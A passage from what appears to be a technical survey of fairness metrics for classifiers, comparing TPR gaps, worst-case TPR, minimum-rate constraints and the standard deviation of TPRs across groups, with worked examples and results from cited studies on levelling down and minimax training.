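Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developer changes some Black patients' ratings from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those the system rated with the least confidence. The system now detects more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer does much more harm. Eventually, further changes would reduce accuracy more than the developer is willing to accept, and some of the recall gap remains. The developer can still close it by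 changing some white patients' ratings from "high risk" to "low risk", but the system then misses more cancers in white patients without detecting any more in Black patients.

Few developers would do this deliberately. But equal opportunity leaves open at what level the TPRs should match, so developers usually pick the most accurate model among those with nearly equal TPRs. This is where the trouble starts. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 55 of every 100 people with a score of 0.55 are real cases, and the threshold is 0.50 for everyone. The developer could narrow the gap in several ways:

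| Change for 100 people | Real cases found | Extra errors | Extra errors per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flagging people who score 0.55 in the better-served group | 55 fewer | 10 | 0.18 |
| Start flagging people who score 0.45 in the worse-served group | 45 more | 10 | 0.22 |
| Start flagging people who score 0.35 in the worse-served group | 35 more | 30 | 0.86 |

If both groups have the same number of real cases, missing one more in the better-served group narrows the gap as much as finding one more in the worse-served group. The way to reach equality with the fewest added errors is therefore to change decisions on uncertain cases in both groups. Closing the gap only by finding more real cases in the worse-served group would mean flagging people with much lower scores, which adds far more errors for each additional real case found. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by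 Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this two-sided strategy is the most accurate for a calibrated classifier. The formula from Song and colleagues in the previous section likewise lowers one group's threshold and raises the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees to predict income on the Adult dataset of US census records. They enforced demographic parity, equal TPRs and equal true negative rates (one minus the FPR) in separate runs. Each time, the rate rose for the group that had the lower rate and fell for the other. Men's rate fell under demographic parity and equal TPRs, and women's fell under equal true negative rates. IBM's AI Fairness 360 gave a similar result with a method that reweights the training data. Some of the toolkit's other code samples didn't improve fairness even on their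 training data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the worse-served group did gain something in these runs, so the runs alone don't show that the other group's loss was pointless. But if each group has its own threshold and nothing caps the total number of flags, lowering one group's threshold never requires raising the other's. The benefit of the better-served group's loss is then higher overall accuracy, which may or may not be worth the missed cases.

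### When every group loses

Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in image classifiers. They tested fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and artificial training images. Averaged over 13 labels, all the existing methods lowered the accuracy of the worse-served group, and all but one lowered its TPR. The gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

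Their explanation starts from the standard split of a model's error into noise in the labels ($N$), bias from a model that can't fit the data ($B$), and variance, the extra error on new data ($V$). The expected gap in error between two groups is

$$\left| (N_1 + B_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + B_2 + V_2) \right|.$$

A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and these datasets usually have only one label per image, so $N$ and $B$ are close to zero, leaving only $|V_1 - V_2|$. Both groups already have a TPR of nearly 1 on the training images, so there is almost no gap there for a penalty on unequal TPRs to reduce. The penalty can still reduce the gap on new images by making the model worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

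This argument applies less to models that can't fit their training data. But language models can show the same pattern. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, predicted occupations from the biographies that Shen and colleagues also used:

| Method | TPR, women (%) | TPR, men (%) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 78.7 | 15.7 |
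| Equal opportunity | 73.4 | 71.4 | 12.0 |
| Removing gender information from the text representation | 78.9 | 76.8 | 12.1 |

(The gap is again the root mean square over occupations, so it is much larger than the difference between the two average TPRs.)

Both methods reduced the gap by about the same amount, but the equal opportunity method lowered each group's TPR by more than seven points, while the other lowered it by less than two. Reporting only the gap would make them look equally good. Although the equal opportunity method reduced the gap on average, the gap grew in 39% of occupations. Zhu and colleagues propose that a method should count as fair only if the gap falls substantially and the TPR of the group that started with the lower TPR doesn't fall. None of the four methods they tested met this standard in more than half of the occupations.

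Ratios have the same blind spot as differences. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, compare a model with group TPRs of 0.50 and 0.60 to one with 0.65 and 0.95. The first looks fairer as a ratio, although everyone is better off with the second. They propose an index that combines the level of the worst-served group with the relative difference:

$$\alpha\,(1 - \text{TPR}_{\min}) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1 - \text{TPR}_{\max}}{1 - \text{TPR}_{\min}},$$

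where $\alpha$ sets the balance and a lower value is supposed to be fairer. There seems to be a mistake in the second term. It equals 1 when the groups are equal and gets smaller as they move apart, so the index rewards inequality. With $\alpha = 0.5$, TPRs of 0.60 and 0.60 score 0.70, while TPRs of 0.55 and 0.95 score 0.28, even though the second pair has a lower minimum as well as a wider gap. It is safer to report the lowest TPR and the gap separately.

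Maheshwari and colleagues also studied what happens as more characteristics are combined, such as sex, then sex and age. The worst-served group did worse with each addition, partly because a group's TPR is a weighted average of its subgroups' TPRs, so the lowest subgroup TPR can't be higher than the lowest group TPR. Random error in small subgroups also lowers the measured minimum. The fairness methods helped less as characteristics were added. On CelebA, the best method improved the result for the worst-served group by 0.26 over ordinary training with one characteristic, but by only 0.03 with four.

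### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a floor. A minimum rate constraint requires

$$\text{TPR}_g \ge \tau \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable TPR. Making a better-served group worse off can never help to satisfy this, unless it frees something that another group needs. With $\tau = 0.65$, Detector 3 passes, while Detectors 1 and 2 fail. Detector 4 passes too, so a floor needs a limit on false alarms just as worst-case TPR does. Mittelstadt and colleagues provide one by looking for the most accurate classifier at each level of the floor.

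They tried this on the Adult dataset by adjusting a separate threshold for each group and discarding every classifier that was worse than another on both accuracy and the chosen rate. Most of their results are for the share of people flagged. When they enforced demographic parity, the share of men flagged fell steadily as the gap between men and women narrowed. When they instead raised the minimum share required for each group, the share of women flagged rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. They report similar behaviour for the TPR, but there were so few real cases that they obtained fewer than ten classifiers to compare. All of these results come from the training data.

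A floor usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary equality does for the same size of gap, because it rules out changes to the better-served group that would narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy. A developer can choose a lower floor. In one comparison, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the share of women flagged only to its level under demographic parity and left the men's share unchanged. This kept more accuracy than demographic parity did but left a gap between the two groups.

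In a hospital, the lost accuracy mostly means unnecessary scans, which someone has to pay for. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and argue that institutions should provide the extra resources. They don't say how high $\tau$ should be, which they think should be decided for each setting.

### The case for equality

Some people would accept levelling down. Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, so they consider an equal outcome better in at least one respect even if nobody gains from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who find no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. But most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and a strict egalitarian would have to regard Detector 2 as better than Detector 3 in at least one respect, even in cancer screening.

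A more common defence is that levelling down can have good effects later. In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents generally saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly degrade a model for the better-served group, so that a company can't profit from the model until it works for everyone. Hardt and colleagues make a similar argument about incentives, that a fairness requirement gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data.

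Levelling down can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents were treated equally in that neither could use the pools, but the closure expressed contempt for the people who had asked to be let in.

Another defence of levelling down is that some people's advantages depend on others being worse off. US colleges that have spent heavily on men's sports may be unable to fund women's sports at the same level without cutting the men's budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that TPR isn't like this, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't use up anyone else's chance of a diagnosis. That is true of the prediction but not always of the follow-up scan, as the example with 43 false alarms showed. Where follow-up is scarce, lowering one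 group's TPR may be the only way to raise another's.

If follow-up isn't scarce, the incentive argument is probably the strongest one for equality. It depends on the decision maker responding by improving the model, and patients are worse off in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that people who apply fairness methods rarely make any such argument, and often don't notice that levelling down has happened.

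### Training for the worst-served group

Martinez and colleagues prove that no group is better off under a model that gives all groups the same average loss than under the minimax model. If the equal-loss model gives every group a loss of $c$, its worst-group loss is also $c$. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so no group's loss under it can be higher than $c$.

The same reasoning applies to TPRs. If some detector gives every group a TPR of 0.80, then the detector with the highest worst-case TPR under the same limits on false alarms gives every group at least 0.80. A regulator who insists on equality can still get it by starting from that detector and lowering the TPRs of the better-served groups. Among Pareto-efficient models, the one with the highest worst-case TPR also has the smallest TPR gap when there are only two groups, but it may not when there are three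 or more.

The standard way to find the minimax model is to train on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and keep adjusting the weights. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) does this after every small batch of training examples. It multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.8 and 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40 after one batch, and 0.69 and 0.31 after a second with the same losses. The first group's weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer the higher one.

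The algorithm of Martinez and colleagues changes the weights more slowly:

1. Train a model with the current weights and record the highest group loss.
2. Identify the groups whose loss is at least as high as the best worst-group loss found so far.
3. Move some of the total weight to those groups, in equal parts, and train again.
4. Keep the new model if its worst-group loss is lower than the previous best.

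The shifts get smaller as the search goes on without success, at one setting from half of the weight to a third, then a quarter. The search relies on another result in the paper, that every Pareto-efficient model is the best one for some set of weights if the possible models and the loss are both convex. Roughly, this means that blending two models gives another permitted model whose loss is no worse than the blend of their losses. The finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

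Both methods usually use a loss computed over all of a group's members, and the group with the highest loss isn't necessarily the one with the lowest TPR. Diana and colleagues' algorithms can directly minimise the highest group FNR, which is equivalent to maximising worst-case TPR. They repeatedly call an ordinary training algorithm and have been proven to converge.

On the intensive care data, Martinez and colleagues predicted from clinical notes whether patients would die. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, the smallest with 0.4% of the patients:

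| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| All groups sampled equally | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equality | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

The ordinary model performed poorly on patients who died, and for them accuracy is the TPR. Sampling the groups equally brought most of the improvement, and minimax training added nearly six points for the worst-served group. The final adjustment is a clear case of levelling down, because it cut the largest difference between groups by a third and average accuracy by almost four points without any gain for the worst-served group.

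### Comparison with simple balancing

Because equal sampling accounted for so much of the improvement, minimax training is worth using only if it does better than equal sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with groups defined by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. They compared ordinary training with nine other methods. Two were simple methods: balancing, which repeats examples from smaller groups until all groups are the same size, and training a separate model for each group. Four aimed at equalized odds. The other three, including Group DRO, aimed to improve performance on the worst-served group or on the examples that the model got wrong.

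None of the methods did significantly better than balancing for the worst-served group on any measure. Balancing beat ordinary training in some cases, mainly on AUC. The results were similar for all three prediction tasks: collapsed lung, fracture, and "No Finding", meaning a scan without any disease.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of three of the equalized odds penalties. With a strong enough penalty, the gaps in TPR and FPR disappeared. But no group's overall performance improved at any strength, because every rise in a group's TPR came with a rise in its FPR, and strong penalties lowered the AUC for all groups. These results are for "No Finding", where a positive is a healthy scan and a missed disease counts as a false positive. The labels, which a radiologist later checked, are also unreliable.

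This fits the explanation of Zietlow and colleagues, who conclude that a large network needs more varied data about the worst-served group. They recommend testing on held-out data, collecting more examples for whichever group does worst, and repeating. When they couldn't collect more photographs, they generated artificial ones by blending similar faces. With men and women as the groups and 10,000 training images, this raised worst-group accuracy only from 85.7% to 85.9%, and the TPR gap grew by about two points. It worked much better when they also split the groups by true label, used the full training set and chose which group to add to as training went on. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the TPR gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

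More recent results look better for worst-group training, but they don't settle the matter. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* describes a penalty that compares the real cases of the lowest-scoring group with all the non-cases in a batch:

$$\max\left(0,\; \log \sum_{\text{non-cases}} e^{\ell_i} + \log \sum_{\substack{\text{real cases in the}\\ \text{lowest-scoring group}}} e^{-\ell_i}\right),$$

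where $\ell_i$ is the raw score before the model turns it into a probability. The first term is close to the highest score of any non-case, and the second is close to minus the lowest score among the group's real cases. The penalty therefore disappears only when even the group's weakest real cases score above the non-cases. A matching penalty covers the group whose non-cases score highest. Lowering the scores of real cases in other groups doesn't reduce the penalty, so it gives no direct reward for levelling down.

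On 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the two penalties together halved the paper's measure of unfairness, from 0.254 to 0.127, while the AUC fell by only 0.007. Group DRO reached 0.163. The standard errors are around 0.05 for most methods, so their ranking is uncertain. More importantly, the comparison omits simple balancing, the strongest method in Zhang and colleagues' study. The most similar method tested, FairBatch, reached 0.195.

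The unfairness measure also consists of ratios between the worst and best groups, and the paper doesn't report the lowest TPR. If two groups went from TPRs of 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.60 and 0.54, the ratio would improve from 0.75 to 0.90 even though both TPRs fell. The small change in AUC makes a general decline of that size unlikely, but AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so TPR could still have fallen at the threshold in use. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) likewise measures subgroup fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest TPR, and does the same for FPR. One more table, with each group's TPR before and after the change, would show whether the worst-served patients had gained.

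## Standard deviation of true positive rates across groups

The standard deviation of TPR summarizes the spread of all the groups' TPRs in one number, whereas the TPR gap depends only on the highest and lowest, and worst-case TPR only on the lowest. With four groups, a reader can look at each group's TPR, but this becomes harder with many groups and models. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) describes a developer who compares spam filters across 15 age groups and 40 languages and may have hundreds of candidate models.

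### The formula and its variants

For $K$ groups whose TPRs have the unweighted mean $\overline{\text{TPR}}$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \left(\text{TPR}_g - \overline{\text{TPR}}\right)^2}.$$

Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023), in *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, proposed this formula for attributes such as race that have more than two values. They also considered the average difference over all pairs of groups but found the standard deviation easier to interpret.

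For Detector 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.7875 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.1125 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| Squared distance | 0.0127 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 | 0.0352 | 0.0130 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.0130, or 0.114. Group 4 accounts for about two thirds of the total because squaring gives large distances extra weight. The average of the four distances, ignoring signs, is only 0.094. The same standard deviation calculation gives 0.130 for Detector 3 and zero for Detectors 2 and 4, which each have the same rate in every group.

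Some researchers divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$. Dividing by $K$ makes sense if the groups are all the groups of interest, and dividing by $K-1$ if they are a sample from a larger set, such as ten hospitals out of hundreds. The choice matters most with few groups. Dividing by $K-1$ raises the result by 41% for two groups, 15% for four and 1% for fifty. It would give Detector 1 a score of 0.131 and Detector 3 a score of 0.150. By default, the Python library NumPy divides by $K$ and pandas divides by $K-1$.

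A developer can also weight each group by its share of the real cases and measure distances from the overall TPR. This gives 0.087 for Detector 1 and 0.090 for Detector 3. Both values are lower than with equal weights because group 4, the worst-served group, has only a tenth of the real cases. The weighted version better reflects the typical real case, but it partly hides results for small groups, the problem that led researchers to compare groups in the first place. Equal weights avoid this problem, but they let a group with very few real cases affect the result as much as a large one.

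### What it adds to the gap

Suppose one detector has group TPRs of 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, and another has 0.90, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. Both have a gap of 0.30 and a worst-case TPR of 0.60. The first has a standard deviation of 0.150 and the second has 0.106, because half of the first detector's groups have the lowest TPR, compared with a quarter of the second's.

With two groups, the standard deviation of TPR adds no information beyond the TPR gap. Each group's TPR is half the gap away from the mean, so the standard deviation is always half the gap.

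With more groups, the gap still sets limits on it. The upper limit comes from measuring each group's distance from the midpoint between the highest and lowest TPR. No group is more than half the gap from that midpoint, so the average squared distance from it is at most $(\text{gap}/2)^2$. The average squared distance from the mean is never larger than from any other point, and therefore

$$\sigma \le \frac{\text{gap}}{2}.$$

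For the lower limit, consider only the highest and lowest groups. They lie on opposite sides of the mean, and their distances from it add up to the gap. The sum of their squared distances is smallest when each is half the gap, which gives $\text{gap}^2/2$. The other groups can only add to this, so $K\sigma^2 \ge \text{gap}^2/2$ and

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

The standard deviations of the two detectors in the example are exactly at these limits for four groups. With a gap of 0.30 and fifty groups, the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, so it adds much more information when there are many groups.

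The mean and standard deviation together also limit how badly any group can do. Suppose the lowest TPR is a distance $d$ below the mean. The other $K-1$ groups must then be a total of $d$ above it, and their squared distances add up to at least $d^2/(K-1)$, which happens when they all have the same TPR. This gives

$$K\sigma^2 \ge d^2 + \frac{d^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{TPR}_{\min} \ge \overline{\text{TPR}} - \sigma\sqrt{K-1}.$$

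Detector 3's lowest TPR is at this limit, since 0.875 − 0.130 × √3 = 0.65. For Detector 1, the limit is 0.590 and the lowest TPR is 0.60. The guarantee weakens as groups are added. The lowest TPR can be two standard deviations below the mean with five groups, and seven with fifty.

### Improvements that count as unfairness

Detector 3's TPR is 0.05 to 0.15 higher than Detector 1's in every group, yet its standard deviation is worse. Groups 2 and 3 gained the most and caught up with group 1, which left group 4 further from the mean.

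If Detector 1's TPR for group 2 rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and nothing else changed, its gap and worst-case TPR would stay the same, but its standard deviation would rise from 0.114 to 0.122. Raising the TPR of any group above the mean increases the standard deviation, whereas it widens the gap only if that group has the highest TPR. A developer who minimises the standard deviation therefore has more ways to improve the score by levelling down than one who minimises the gap.

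The result for Detectors 1 and 3 also depends on the squaring. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) defines two measures for more than two groups, the largest difference between any pair and the average absolute difference over all pairs, and applies them to the share of people flagged. Applied to TPRs, the average over pairs is 0.158 for Detector 1 and 0.150 for Detector 3, the opposite order from the standard deviation. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the sum of the squared pairwise differences divided by $K^2$. Detector 3 has three pairs that differ by 0.30 and three that don't differ at all, whereas Detector 1 has only one pair that differs by 0.30, and squaring gives the smaller differences between its other pairs less weight.

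### What it hides

The standard deviation can be zero at any level of performance, as Detector 2 shows. Likewise, group TPRs of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10 have the same standard deviation as Detector 1's TPRs, which are each 0.50 higher.

The standard deviation also doesn't show whether most groups are served well or badly, or which group does worst. Detector 3, which serves three groups well and one badly, has a standard deviation of 0.130. A detector with TPRs of 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.95 would have the same standard deviation, although it serves only one group well.

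With many groups, the standard deviation can also make a serious failure look minor. If a detector has a TPR of 0.90 for 49 groups and 0.40 for one, the standard deviation is 0.07. It is also 0.07 for a detector with a TPR of 0.97 for half of the fifty groups and 0.83 for the other half. The first detector misses 60% of the real cases in one group, while the second misses no more than 17% in any group.

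The standard deviation also depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. If the auditor split Detector 3's group 1 into two groups, each with a TPR of 0.95, the standard deviation would fall from 0.130 to 0.120 even though the detector's decisions stayed the same. The gap and the worst-case TPR would not change. Comparing standard deviations between studies that use different numbers of groups is therefore risky.

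### Averaging over classes

Research on occupation classifiers uses a similar-looking formula for a different purpose. *Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced the biographies task that Shen and colleagues also used, and measured the difference between women's and men's TPRs separately for each occupation. To get a single score, later work takes the root mean square (RMS) of these gaps over the set of occupations $C$:

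$$\text{RMS gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},c} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},c}\right)^2}.$$

The standard deviation of TPR averages over groups and measures distances from the mean, while the RMS gap averages over classes and measures distances from zero. If every occupation has a gap of 0.10 in favour of men, the RMS gap is 0.10, even though the gaps don't vary. With only two groups, each occupation's standard deviation is half the size of its gap, so the RMS gap is on a scale twice as large.

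*What's in a Name?* (2019) and *Social Norm Bias* (2021) both explain that squaring the gaps gives more weight to larger ones, which are the most worth reducing. For example, two occupations with gaps of 0.10 each have an RMS gap of 0.10, while gaps of 0.20 and zero give 0.14, although the mean is 0.10 in both cases. Because a single large gap can still have little effect on the RMS across 28 occupations, *What's in a Name?* also reports the largest gap.

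*MABEL* (2022) reports the RMS gap alongside the difference between women's and men's overall TPRs, partly because some occupations have far more biographies than others. The RMS gap counts each occupation equally. It also prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, which helps explain why, in Zhu and colleagues' results, it was much larger than the difference between the average TPRs.

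Squaring the gaps, however, removes their signs, which show which gender has the higher TPR. *Bias in Bios* found that the gaps tended to favour whichever gender was already more common in an occupation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the classifier recognises 70% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 140 women and 640 men, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool that was 18% women instead of 20%. An equally large gap in the other direction would make the pool more balanced, but the RMS gap would be the same. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) therefore reports the correlation between each occupation's gap and the share of women in it.

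### The generalized entropy index

Economists often measure income inequality relative to the average income, and some fairness tools do the same with error rates. According to Lum and colleagues, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT both use the generalized entropy index, which for group TPRs is

$$\text{GE}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{K\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \left[\left(\frac{\text{TPR}_g}{\overline{\text{TPR}}}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right],$$

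where $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the index is to different parts of the range and can't be 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the formula simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma/\overline{\text{TPR}})^2$, half the square of the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. A separate formula covers $\alpha = 1$ and gives the Theil index, which *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) includes in a set of benchmark measures to capture unfairness between individuals as well as between groups.

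Dividing by the mean favors detectors with a higher mean TPR, but not enough to put Detector 3 ahead. With $\alpha = 2$, Detector 1 scores 0.0105 and Detector 3 scores 0.0110. These small values are also hard to interpret. Like the ratios discussed under equal opportunity, the index changes if researchers use FNRs instead of TPRs, while the standard deviation stays the same.

### Who reports a standard deviation, and of what

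Lum and colleagues included the variance in their list of measures in 2022, but had found nobody using it to summarise differences between groups. It is still uncommon. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 works on federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their data. They list four as using a standard deviation. All four apply it to a measure of overall performance, such as accuracy, and only two also apply it to a narrower rate. The standard deviation is probably rare largely because most of the 48 works considered only two groups, and with two groups it is just half the gap.

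Poulain and colleagues' work is one of the four. They predicted which hospital patients would die, with five racial and ethnic groups. In an ordinary federated system (FedAvg), a central server averages the hospitals' models and gives more weight to hospitals with more patients. Poulain and colleagues had each hospital also report a fairness score, which can be the standard deviation of TPR, and shifted weight towards hospitals with better scores. They compared this with FairFed, which favours hospitals whose own fairness score is close to the score for all patients together. The table shows results for simulated patients in the five most populous US states and for real intensive care patients divided at random among five imaginary hospitals:

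| Patients | Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of TPR | Worst-case TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | FedAvg | 90.0 | 0.102 | 0.441 |
| Simulated | FairFed | 89.5 | 0.066 | 0.509 |
| Simulated | Poulain and colleagues | 89.3 | 0.052 | 0.502 |
| Intensive care | FedAvg | 76.6 | 0.051 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care | FairFed | 76.0 | 0.035 | 0.749 |
| Intensive care | Poulain and colleagues | 76.4 | 0.034 | 0.734 |

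The two fairness methods improved on FedAvg on both measures. Poulain and colleagues' method had the lowest standard deviation in each case, while FairFed had the highest worst-case TPR. The differences between the two methods are too small to show which is better, since the worst-case TPR for the simulated patients varied by about 0.08 between the five test rounds.

The limit derived above means that, with five groups, the mean TPR can be at most two standard deviations above the lowest. For the simulated patients, the mean was therefore at most 0.61 with Poulain and colleagues' method and 0.64 with FairFed. Averaged across groups, both models missed more than a third of the patients who died, despite an accuracy of about 89%. Poulain and colleagues didn't report each group's TPR, so it isn't clear which groups gained.

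The same reasoning can also help find errors. For another set of simulated patients, FairFed has a reported worst-case TPR of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.042. The gap between the highest and lowest TPR could then be at most 0.042 × √10 = 0.13, so every group would have a TPR below 0.20. FedAvg had similar accuracy and a TPR of at least 0.57 in every group, so 0.062 is probably a misprint for something like 0.62.

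Other work on federated learning measures the spread across institutions instead of groups of people. *Anti-Matthew FL* (2023) aims for a model that is equally accurate, and equally biased in its decisions, at every institution. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) uses the standard deviation of the institutions' accuracies to measure egalitarian fairness. Its example is a hospital network that wants patients to get the same quality of care everywhere, even though one hospital has worse scanners.

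Carey and Wu distinguish reducing the standard deviation across institutions from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they help the worst-off. Their example for the difference principle is a rural hospital with too few patients to train a good model alone. They measure success by how much more the least advantaged hospital gains over FedAvg than the other hospitals do on average. Researchers often conflate the two aims, but Carey and Wu point out that giving the most weight to the least advantaged institution doesn't necessarily reduce the standard deviation. Similarly, replacing Detector 2 with Detector 3 raises the lowest group TPR from 0.60 to 0.65 but also raises the standard deviation across groups from zero to 0.130.

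In computer vision, Moussi and colleagues' face detection study takes the standard deviation of TPR itself. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), also on face images, instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest FNR, which equals the TPR gap. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports a "standard deviation bias" calculated from accuracies. One of its tests asks a model whether the person in a photograph is old, and compares two ways of correcting the model's poor performance on old women. One raises the score for "old" on every image, and the other adjusts it according to which parts of the network an image activates:

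| Correction | TPR gap | Standard deviation of accuracy | Lowest subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.555 |
| Same for every image | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.700 |
| Depends on the image | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.756 |

The uniform correction has the smaller TPR gap, but the other correction does better on the remaining two measures. However, the standard deviation here covers four subgroups: old women, old men, young women and young men. Accuracy among old people is the TPR, and accuracy among young people is one minus the FPR. A model with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.10 for both sexes would satisfy equalized odds but still have a standard deviation of 0.20. The measure therefore mixes differences between the sexes with differences between the two kinds of error.

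Standard deviations in results tables can also describe variation across training runs rather than across groups. Shen and colleagues, for example, report a TPR gap of 10.83 ± 1.40 points for their penalty method on tweets, where 1.40 is the standard deviation over ten runs.

### The four detectors on all three measures

Detector 4 comes first or joint first on every measure because it flags everyone, and only a limit on false alarms rules it out. The other three detectors have the same FPR, and of the three, Detector 3 finds the most real cases in every group. Detector 3 ranks ahead of Detectors 1 and 2 on worst-case TPR, level with Detector 1 and behind Detector 2 on the TPR gap, and last on the standard deviation.

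| | Group TPRs | TPR gap (rank) | Worst-case TPR (rank) | Standard deviation (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.30 (joint 3rd) | 0.60 (joint 3rd) | 0.114 (3rd) |
| Detector 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 (joint 1st) | 0.60 (joint 3rd) | 0 (joint 1st) |
| Detector 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 | 0.30 (joint 3rd) | 0.65 (2nd) | 0.130 (4th) |
| Detector 4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 (joint 1st) | 1.0 (1st) | 0 (joint 1st) |

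## Measuring the three from small groups

The comparisons so far have treated each group's TPR as known. In practice, a developer estimates it from a test set, and the estimate differs from the true rate by chance. On average, these errors lower the observed worst-case TPR and raise the observed TPR gap and standard deviation, so a detector tested on few cases tends to look less fair than it is.

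### Counting real cases

Only real cases enter a TPR, so the size of a group can be misleading. If a detector finds each of a group's $n$ real cases independently with probability $p$, the standard error of the observed TPR, its typical distance from $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A group of 5,000 people with a base rate of 0.01 has 50 real cases, while a group of 200 people with a base rate of 0.50 has 100. If the true TPR is 0.80 in both, the standard error of the estimated TPR is 0.057 in the large group and 0.040 in the small one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

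Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for planning a test. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, using a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where no difference exists. With equal numbers of real cases, each group needs about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

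Detecting a difference between TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70 takes about 290 real cases per group, and between 0.80 and 0.75 it takes about 1,090. At a base rate of 0.05, finding 290 real cases means testing about 5,800 people. For an income prediction model, Singh and colleagues found that auditing the TPR took around 1.6 times as many people as auditing demographic parity, which uses everyone in the group.

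The most efficient audit doesn't always test equal numbers of people from each group. If two groups have the same TPR but base rates of 0.10 and 0.02, it tests about 2.2 times as many people from the second group.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose a detector has a true TPR of exactly 0.80 in four groups, and the test set has 25 real cases from each. The standard error is 0.08, so one group will probably score well below 0.80 and another well above it. The first row of the table shows what a developer should expect to see, and the others change the number of cases or groups:

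| Groups | Real cases per group | Expected worst-case TPR | Expected TPR gap | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

(The last column is the square root of the expected variance, dividing by $K-1$. Dividing by $K$ gives about 0.07 in the first row.)

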